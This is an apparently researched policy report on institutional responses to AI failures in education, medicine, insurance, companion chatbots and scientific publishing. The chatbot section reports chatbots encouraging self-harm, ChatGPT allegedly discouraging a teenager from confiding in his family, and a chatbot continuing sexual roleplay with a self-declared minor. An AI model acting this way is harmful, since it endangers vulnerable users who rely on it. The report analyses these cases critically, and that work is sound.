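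Supervised assessment also takes a lot of staff time. A fifteen-minute oral exam for a class of 200 takes one examiner 50 hours, before any marking or retakes. The chair of a professors' association committee told Newsday that many part-time lecturers in the United States earn roughly $2,000 per class, and that their workload has already grown as they redesign courses around AI. A timed exam also can't fully replace an essay that a student researches and revises over several weeks.

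The change is hardest for online courses. Washington State's instructors pointed out that some programmes cannot easily cut back on writing or assess students in person. Mills notes that online classes without fixed hours make college possible for many parents and working-class students. If such a course starts requiring supervised exams, a student with a job and small children may have to drop it, even if they never used a chatbot.

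## What changed after clinical and insurance algorithms failed patients?

Unlike students accused of cheating, who usually learn that a detector flagged their essay, patients seldom learn that an algorithm affected their care. A missed diagnosis or a refused claim looks much the same whether or not software was involved. The best-known medical cases became public only after researchers, lawyers or journalists investigated them.

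### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged the patient in 18 per cent of those stays. It caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the Michigan results cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). A nurse would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with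 sepsis.

Other hospitals got very different results. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Outside tests of Epic's first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One likely problem was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so they learn little from an alert that follows the order. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

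The best test of the revision is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which examined 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran unseen, so both scored the same patients. The new model did better at every site. With the thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old model.

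| New model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case developing within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results. Wong and colleagues warn that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them locally.

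Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases the alert caught at Michigan from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. However, doctors may not have needed an alert for patients who arrived so ill.

The comparison may also favour the model whose alerts doctors could see. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

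This is still unusually good evidence that a vendor's response to criticism improved its product. It doesn't show that fewer patients died, because the study wasn't designed to measure that. The benefit also depends on whether staff act on the alerts, so a more accurate model may achieve nothing if they have learned to ignore it. Even the original model, which had a poor record elsewhere, sped up treatment in a randomised trial that Tarabichi and colleagues ran in MetroHealth's emergency department. When doctors and pharmacists saw its warnings, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

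The improvement also reached hospitals slowly. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new model for live predictions in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### The FDA's guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software, but in 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. One condition, listed in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. Another is that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The FDA published its interpretation of the conditions in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026.

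Neither version of the guidance seems to have been mainly a reaction to an AI failure. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) bases the guidance on the 2016 law and mentions no incident. The docket dates from 2017, four years before the Michigan study. The 2022 version did list sepsis-warning software as an example of a regulated device. The study may have influenced that choice, but the FDA did not say so.

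The 2026 revision seems to have been a reaction to complaints about too much regulation. Senator Bill Cassidy had objected that the 2022 version departed from the law, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

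Medmarc, an insurer of medical device companies, thinks the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software significantly relaxes the requirements. The law firm Covington (2026) disagrees and points out that many existing policies remain. The guidance is non-binding, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. A company can ignore the FDA's interpretation, but it risks enforcement under the law itself.

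### Insurance cover that ended early

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a part of Medicare that had 33 million members in 2024. Some of them used nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, alleging that it had used the prediction to override doctors and cut off care. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides caregivers and does not decide coverage.

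On 6 February 2024 the Medicare agency sent insurers a memo about algorithms, "apparently in light of recent litigation", according to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. Members of the House had also asked the agency the previous November to look into insurers' algorithms (Reed Smith, 2024), and Norton Rose Fulbright mentions inquiries by two Senate panels.

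The memo allows insurers to use AI as an aid. But according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, an insurer breaks the rules if its algorithm bases a decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and notes. The memo was reactive, but the rule behind it was not a response to the lawsuit. DLA Piper (2024) traces the rule to a regulation from April 2023, seven months before the lawsuit, and observes that much of the memo repeats earlier guidance.

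A US agency generally can't create a binding duty with a memo. It has to propose a regulation, invite comments and then publish the final text. But it can enforce a regulation that a memo explains, for example by auditing an insurer, fining it or stopping it from enrolling new members. After February 2024, no insurer could plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

But the memo did not give patients access to the algorithm's prediction, and it cannot ensure that a human reviewer thinks independently. If a reviewer approves whatever the software predicts, the file still has a person's name on it, much as LoDuca's signature made it look as if he had checked cases he had never looked up.

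### Did insurers deny less care?

The available figures show no fall in denials after the memo. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve care before it will pay. Insurers fully or partly denied 7.4 per cent of requests in 2022, 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 7.7 per cent in 2024. UnitedHealth's rate in 2024 was 12.8 per cent, the highest of the large insurers KFF compared.

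UnitedHealth and others had stopped requiring approval for some services. If they had nearly always approved those services, the remaining requests would include a larger share of doubtful ones, and the denial rate could rise without insurers becoming stricter. But KFF's figures imply that denials per 100 members also rose, from about 11.5 in 2023 to 13 in 2024, and dropping requirements cannot cause that.

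The memo may still have worked where it was most needed, in care that follows a hospital stay, which was the only care nH Predict concerned. The figures combine all kinds of care, from chemotherapy to nursing homes, so they could hide an improvement there. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, but there is no matching public figure for 2024. The Medicare agency is only now testing the collection of data by type of service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

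Appeals are an even less reliable guide. In 2024 patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had cited a similar figure, a reversal rate above 90 per cent, as evidence that nH Predict was usually wrong. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some requests are denied at first only because paperwork is missing. Successful appeals amounted to about 9 per cent of all denials, but the true error rate could be well above that because many patients with a good case never appeal.

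Federal inspectors have a better method, which is to have experts check a random sample of denials against Medicare's rules. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported the results for denials from one week in June 2019. In 13 per cent of the prior authorisation denials, the patient had been entitled to the care. Inspectors could check nursing-home denials from before and after the memo in the same way. To learn whether patients were better off, they would also have to track falls, deaths, returns to hospital and other outcomes.

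California went further than the memo with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, any software an insurer uses must account for the patient's own circumstances, and only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. State regulators can inspect the software. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 probably doesn't protect the patients whose cases drew attention to the problem. KFF's figures don't measure the law's effect because they end in 2024.

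Since January 2026 the Medicare agency has itself been testing AI for prior authorisation of selected services in traditional Medicare in six states. This test will be easier to evaluate than the memo because researchers can compare those six states with the others, whereas the memo applied to every Medicare Advantage insurer at once.

### Invented text in medical records

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, sometimes made up whole sentences (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). In one transcript, it had invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". More than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla.

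*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study that Schellmann had co-written, provided the most careful evidence in the story. The researchers ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper twice in spring 2023, and 187 clips (1.4 per cent) produced invented text in at least one run. The rate was 1.7 per cent for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2 per cent for other speakers. People with aphasia pause for longer, which probably explains part of the difference, because Whisper tends to fill silence with words.

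Developers quoted in the news story gave much higher figures. One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts. The difference in length between the clips and full transcripts could explain much of the gap. The clips averaged about ten seconds, so a fifteen-minute consultation contains about 90 of them. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing invented text, the whole transcript would have about a 60 per cent chance of containing some.

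Much of the improvement in Whisper came before the publicity. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated their test in December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. They had chosen those clips because Whisper had invented text for them before, so regression to the mean would explain some of the drop. But 125 of the clips had failed in both spring runs, so a fall to 12 by chance is very unlikely. The researchers credit a November update, almost a year before the news story.

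At least one later version of Whisper still invents text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the rate from 87 to 27 per cent on another set of such recordings by adjusting the model's internal activity. These rates do not apply directly to consultations, where people talk most of the time.

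Nabla (2024) responded two days after the story, saying that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations and that a second program splits each note into single facts and keeps only those it can confirm from the transcript and the patient's context. This can remove claims that the note-writing model made up, but not sentences that Whisper made up, because those are already in the transcript.

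A recording would reveal such errors, but Nabla deleted the audio by default. It cited privacy and said that clinicians could keep a recording if their employer and the patient agreed. It also wrote that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue in nine million consultations. Doctors would have had to notice the errors from memory, so this is weak evidence about how often they happened.

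Hospitals kept using these tools. Within weeks of the story, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, was comparing two AI scribes, one of them Nabla's, with ordinary note-taking. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026), doctors improved somewhat on measures of burnout, but both scribes made clinically significant errors.

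### How often AI scribes get notes wrong

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, so it can make mistakes in both the transcript and the summary. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated some of their own AI-drafted notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked individual sentences. At least one of that study's researchers works for Tortus AI, a company in this field. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed tests of the 20 scribes that the Canadian province had approved.

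| Test | Material | Invented content | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes, summer 2024 | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes left something out |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | 1.47% of sentences | 3.45% omission rate |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Two simulated consultations | 9 of 20 scribes | 12 scribes recorded something wrongly, 17 missed details |

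The percentages can't show whether scribes have improved, because the researchers counted different things. If 1.47 per cent of sentences contain something invented and errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one invention. That is more than twice the share of notes in which the Davis doctors noticed any.

Most errors are harmless if the doctor reads the draft, and many Canadian physicians objected that Ontario's tests ignored this step. The Davis doctors judged that 5.3 per cent of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. But doctors changed nothing in 14.9 per cent of the 960 notes with editing data. If those notes were as likely as the rest to contain a dangerous error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes from the two-month pilot would have entered patients' records with a dangerous error uncorrected.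 The real number could be lower, because good drafts need less editing, or higher, because a doctor who edits a note can still miss an error such as a wrong dose.

Plausible errors are particularly hard to catch in review. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. The AI scribe recorded that the splint had been applied. Because the clinician had mentioned a splint, a quick check would not have exposed the mistake, just as it would not expose a legal citation to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim.

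Ontario had approved its 20 scribes after the tests, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The auditor recommended that doctors confirm in the software that they have checked each note. The province's procurement minister replied that doctors still make the final decisions, CP24 (2026) reports, and the purchasing agency agreed only to study whether it could require confirmation. Such a requirement would have the same weakness as the courts' certification rules, because a busy doctor can click to confirm without reading the note. The auditor will check on progress after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank.

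In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch found wrong drug names and diagnoses in notes written by AI scribes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that 27 such products are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so AI notes are best judged against them. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and doctors' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40) but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs are too few to establish which notes are better. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patients' satisfaction. *AI Scribes in Health Care* points out that the effect on patients' health remains largely unstudied.

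### Bans and unapproved tools

Some hospitals have told staff not to use chatbots. In May 2023 a public health service in Perth, Australia, ordered staff at its five hospitals to stop writing patients' notes with ChatGPT after it discovered the practice. Its chief executive was worried about confidentiality. A hospital can block a website on its own computers, but doctors can still use it on their phones.

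Surveys suggest that many clinicians use generative AI, but they are poor evidence of how many break a rule by doing so. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners through an online network for doctors. One in five had used generative AI in clinical work, most often to write up appointments or suggest diagnoses. The survey did not cover whether anyone had approved the tool.

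Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI products to hospitals, commissioned a survey of about 500 American health workers and administrators that did ask about approval. About 40 per cent said they knew of colleagues who used unapproved AI tools, and nearly a fifth said they had used one themselves. The company gains if hospitals decide to buy an approved product, although that doesn't make the numbers wrong. People who have broken a rule may deny it, even in an anonymous survey.

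Using AI tools without approval can do damage. In September 2024, an unapproved AI scribe in Ontario exposed hospital patients' information to current and former staff, according to the province's Auditor General. The province had not yet approved any scribes, so a doctor who wanted one had no official option.

Neither survey compares hospitals that ban AI with hospitals that don't, so they can't show whether bans reduce its use or only make people hide it. Offering an approved scribe might work better than a ban, because it removes the main reason to use a private one. A hospital group could test this by introducing the approved tool at randomly chosen sites first and surveying staff anonymously at every site. It should also check a sample of notes against recordings, with patients' consent, because an approved tool can make mistakes too.

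## What followed deaths linked to chatbots?

A doctor can catch an AI scribe's mistake before it harms a patient, but when someone in distress talks to a chatbot alone, usually nobody is there to catch its mistakes. One of the first such failures to become widely known involved no deaths, but it left people with less help than before.

### Tessa and the helpline

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, decided to close its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had contacted the year before. NEDA cited long waits and legal risk. It planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa but denied that Tessa was a replacement for the helpline.

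At the end of May, days before the helpline was due to close, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and posted the results on Instagram. She had received advice to count calories, weigh herself regularly and try to lose weight, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot offline within about a day.

Tessa was originally more cautious, with replies that researchers had written in advance. In a randomised trial of about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, that version reduced their worries about weight and shape. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added generative AI, so the version that failed was not the one in the trial. NEDA said that nobody had consulted it about the change.

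Withdrawing Tessa ended its bad advice. But the helpline closed anyway, so the people who had relied on it were left with NEDA's web pages and screening questionnaire, or other charities' helplines. Nobody appears to have checked how many of them found help.

### The lawsuits

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, earlier that year. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts her argument that the chatbots' conversations with Sewell amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and had caused his death. She also sued the founders and Google, which had backed the company. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed to settle it and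 several similar cases in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

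It is hard to establish that a chatbot caused harm in such cases because people may already be in distress when they turn to one. JCOTS found growing evidence linking chatbot use with emotional harm, but little evidence that chatbot use causes that harm across a population.

One study that JCOTS cites covered over 390,000 messages from 19 people who said long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 per cent. These rates don't describe ordinary users, because the researchers chose people who reported serious harm.

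### What the companies changed

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, they could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to reduce to zero. To find minors who had lied about their age, it planned to combine its own age-estimation model with other companies' technology.

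Character.AI imposed the ban in response to publicity and official pressure. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The day before, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

Young people can still use the site to make videos and stories with the characters despite the ban, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, objected that the ban had removed only one of several harmful features.

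OpenAI let teenagers keep chatting but restricted what ChatGPT would do. The company estimates users' ages from their behaviour and gives those it believes are under 18 a more limited version. It has said it will treat users as minors when it is unsure of their age, which should protect more teenagers but also restrict more adults. Parents can link their account to their child's, and automated systems look for signs of severe distress. In August 2026 OpenAI added a version for 13- to 17-year-olds with stronger protections around self-harm and romantic chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

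The only test of the warnings to parents described here involved just four linked parents. Two of them received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent.

### What the states required

Illinois had already restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Under its law, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. The law is meant to ensure that a trained person is responsible for a patient's care.

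The Illinois law doesn't stop anyone from discussing their problems with a general chatbot not sold as therapy. At least one therapy app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois, and some of them may have turned to ChatGPT instead. That could be worse for them, since JCOTS cites a study in which models trained for mental health support handled crises significantly better than general-purpose ones.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users in crisis to help. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot isn't human, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

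From July 2027, companies must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret because referrals rise both when more users are in distress and when software gets better at detecting it.

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and legislators in over 30 had introduced almost 100 bills that year, according to JCOTS. Several states, including Washington, Oregon and Georgia, modelled their proposals on SB 243 before anyone could know whether it worked. By the end of July, it had been in force for seven months. Some of its original supporters had withdrawn their endorsement after industry won exemptions for products such as video games.

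Congress had not passed a chatbot law by then. The House had approved a bill requiring crisis resources and break reminders for minors, but the senators' proposed ban on AI companions for under-18s had not advanced since its introduction.

### Where did the young users go?

No published study appears to have measured teenagers' chatbot use before and after Character.AI's ban, or tracked whether they moved to other services. The number of people affected is also uncertain. SiliconANGLE put it at about 10 per cent of 20 million users, but that estimate depends on knowing users' ages.

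*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 people who had introduced themselves on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat service. Half said they were aged 13 to 17 and a third gave no age, so minors made up about three quarters of those who gave one. These were unusually keen users, and the share of minors was probably lower on the site as a whole. The data were collected by March 2025, so they show who stood to lose access but not what happened to those users.

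The company's later figures don't help much. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that a sworn statement in the company's bankruptcy case gives about 12 million monthly users, who average two hours a day. That is 8 million fewer than the figure from the time of the ban, a drop four times the estimated number of minors. But the statement doesn't specify whether the company counted users before or after it removed minors, and adults may have left too. It also describes the removal as taking several months, so a study that treated 25 November as the single date of removal would be misleading.

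The easiest way around the ban is to claim to be an adult. Blake and colleagues described the site's earlier age checks as weak but had only anecdotal evidence that children got past them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that doubts about the new checks surfaced within a day of the announcement. No one has yet published a measurement of their accuracy.

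Suppose 2 million of 20 million users are minors, and an age check catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and lock out 900,000 adults until they proved their age. The minors it missed might be less safe than before, because adult accounts lack the stricter filters the company applies to teenagers.

Teenagers can also switch to another chatbot, much as Italians looked for ways around their country's ChatGPT ban. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey carried out just before Character.AI's ban, 59 per cent of American teenagers already used ChatGPT and only 9 per cent used Character.AI. ChatGPT was also the favourite in a British survey of teenagers who used AI companions.

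A switch from Character.AI to ChatGPT might even be an improvement. JCOTS describes a test in which researchers posed as teenagers in crisis on 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for companion chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots also named a specific source of help in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent. Teenagers who moved from Character.AI to a smaller companion app, however, may have gained nothing. Repeating Pew's survey with such apps listed separately could help show where teenagers went.

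### Distress at losing access

The evidence on how teenagers reacted to losing the chatbots is anecdotal and mixed. Jones reported on their unhappiness as the ban began in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. But one self-described teenager quoted in *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* was angry but also glad because "my addiction might be over finally".

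Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers or concern them. One person had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access to it because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform after it asked to verify their face, because they were afraid of being hacked or identified. Some supported limits on sexual content but wanted to keep the chats that comforted them.

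Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to infer who was a teenager, and they paraphrased the posts to protect people's privacy. They didn't count how many users reacted in each way. Their study shows that some young people experienced age limits as a loss, but not how common that was or how long it lasted.

### Why deaths can't settle the question

Suicide is rare enough that even a large effect can go undetected. Suppose 10 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, roughly the American rate for older teenagers, and a ban reduces the risk by a tenth. Among 2 million affected users, about 180 would die in a year instead of 200. Such a number commonly varies by about 14 in either direction by chance alone.

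To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each of two groups, one with the ban and one without.

| Outcome over a year | Without the ban | With the ban | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide among the chatbot's users | 10 per 100,000 | 9 per 100,000 | 15 million |
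| Suicide among all teenagers, if 9% used the chatbot | 10 per 100,000 | 9.91 per 100,000 | 1.9 billion |
| Serious thoughts of suicide among users | 20% | 18% | 6,000 |

The first comparison would need more 13- to 17-year-olds than live in the United States. The second explains why a rise or fall in national suicide statistics can't show whether the ban worked. The statistics also couldn't reveal whether the ban had raised the risk by a tenth, for example by cutting off lonely teenagers. Researchers have had a similar problem with warnings about antidepressants for young people.

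Surveys of suicidal thoughts are far more practical. About one in five American high school students report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so about 12,000 participants across the two groups would be enough. A fall in such thoughts would be valuable in itself, though it would not prove that fewer people died.

The age limit allows a comparison between users two months short of 18, who lost open-ended chat, and otherwise similar users two months past 18, who kept it. Researchers could have surveyed both groups about their sleep, loneliness, distress and use of other chatbots, although the younger group would soon have turned 18 and regained access. A simple before-and-after comparison would be much weaker because OpenAI introduced parental controls and SB 243 took effect within a few months of the ban.

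This study would now be difficult to do with Character.AI's records. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In December it announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. The sale would not include the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Age limits, safer design or continued access

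People who favour age limits argue that children shouldn't be the ones to test an unpredictable product. The campaign group NCOSE praised Character.AI's ban and urged OpenAI, xAI and Meta to copy it. Others want governments to step in. The National Parents Union's *NPU Statement on Character.AI's Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025) calls voluntary action by companies "a Band-Aid".

Young users' accounts give this side some support. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a chatbot that continued a sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage, and Blake and colleagues found similar complaints. Members of Character.AI's Discord server also held a poll, in which 57 per cent of about 4,000 voters chose 17 as the youngest age at which someone should use the service unsupervised. Some voters may have been adults who blamed younger users for the site's stricter filters.

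Supporters of age limits also point to social media, where governments waited years for better evidence. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) quotes the paediatrics professor Dana Suskind, who hopes that society won't "sleepwalk into this next tech revolution".

Those who favour safer design reply that adults get hurt too. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, objected that the ban left in place the features that make people emotionally dependent. JCOTS recommends changing the defaults for everyone. Chatbots would flatter users less, avoid romantic conversations unless an adult opted in, suggest a break every two hours, and not try to make people feel guilty for leaving. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that companies should have a legal duty of care instead of making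 voluntary promises.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) also supports targeted safeguards and parental controls, but opposes blanket bans and age verification as failed ideas from social media policy.

Safer design works without knowing users' ages, but it is no better tested than a ban. JCOTS acknowledges little evidence that any particular feature causes harm across a population, which is one reason it wants companies to report serious incidents. Companies could test many of these changes by giving them to randomly chosen users first, and legislators could reasonably require them to publish the results.

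The third position is that bans take away some people's only support. In a survey that JCOTS cites, 13 per cent of young Americans, or about 5.4 million, had used generative AI for mental health advice. Blake and colleagues found teenagers creating characters to comfort them through exams, break-ups and questions about their gender. They argue that dividing users simply by age ignores why they use the chatbot.

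There is less evidence that this comfort improves anyone's health. The encouraging studies are mostly small and short. In one trial of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions, depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three months. Companion chatbots also performed poorly in simulated crises, which suggests that they are least dependable when a teenager urgently needs help.

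A chatbot that responds badly in a crisis can still be the only thing a lonely teenager talks to. The Tech Justice Law Project supported action against Character.AI but worried about cutting off young users who had become dependent on it. Reducing the daily limit over four weeks was better than shutting them out overnight, and a company could use such a period to connect them with a person who can help.

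## Have journals' disclosure rules changed how researchers use AI?

Scientific journals reacted to ChatGPT much sooner than lawmakers reacted to companion chatbots. In January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, *Nature*'s news team reported that at least four papers and preprints had listed the chatbot as an author. By the end of that month, several leading journals had rules on AI.

### The rules of 2023

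The *Nature* journals refused to accept a language model as an author because a program can't answer for the work. They also told researchers to report in the paper any use of such a model. The JAMA journals, a leading American medical group, adopted similar rules a week later. In May the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, told authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper.

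*Science* went further, banning AI-generated text and saying it would treat violations as misconduct. That November it dropped the ban and let authors use AI if they declared it.

The next famous failure came in February 2024, when *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article containing a nonsensically labeled, AI-generated figure of a rat with enormous genitals. Readers mocked it online, and the journal retracted the article three days after publishing it. The authors had disclosed in the article that they used the image generator Midjourney, but the journal still published the figure.

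The rat figure seems to have led to few new rules, since *Nature* had already banned most AI-generated images in June 2023. It mainly pressured editors and reviewers to look at what authors had disclosed.

### More than five million papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) evaluates journals' AI policies using data on 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, about 70 per cent of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of the journals with a policy, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure.

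To estimate how much AI writing the papers contained, they used word frequencies in the abstracts. Language models overuse certain adjectives, so a group of abstracts that mixes human and AI writing should contain each adjective at a rate somewhere between the two. For a word *w*,

share of abstracts with *w* = (1 − α) × *h*(*w*) + α × *a*(*w*)

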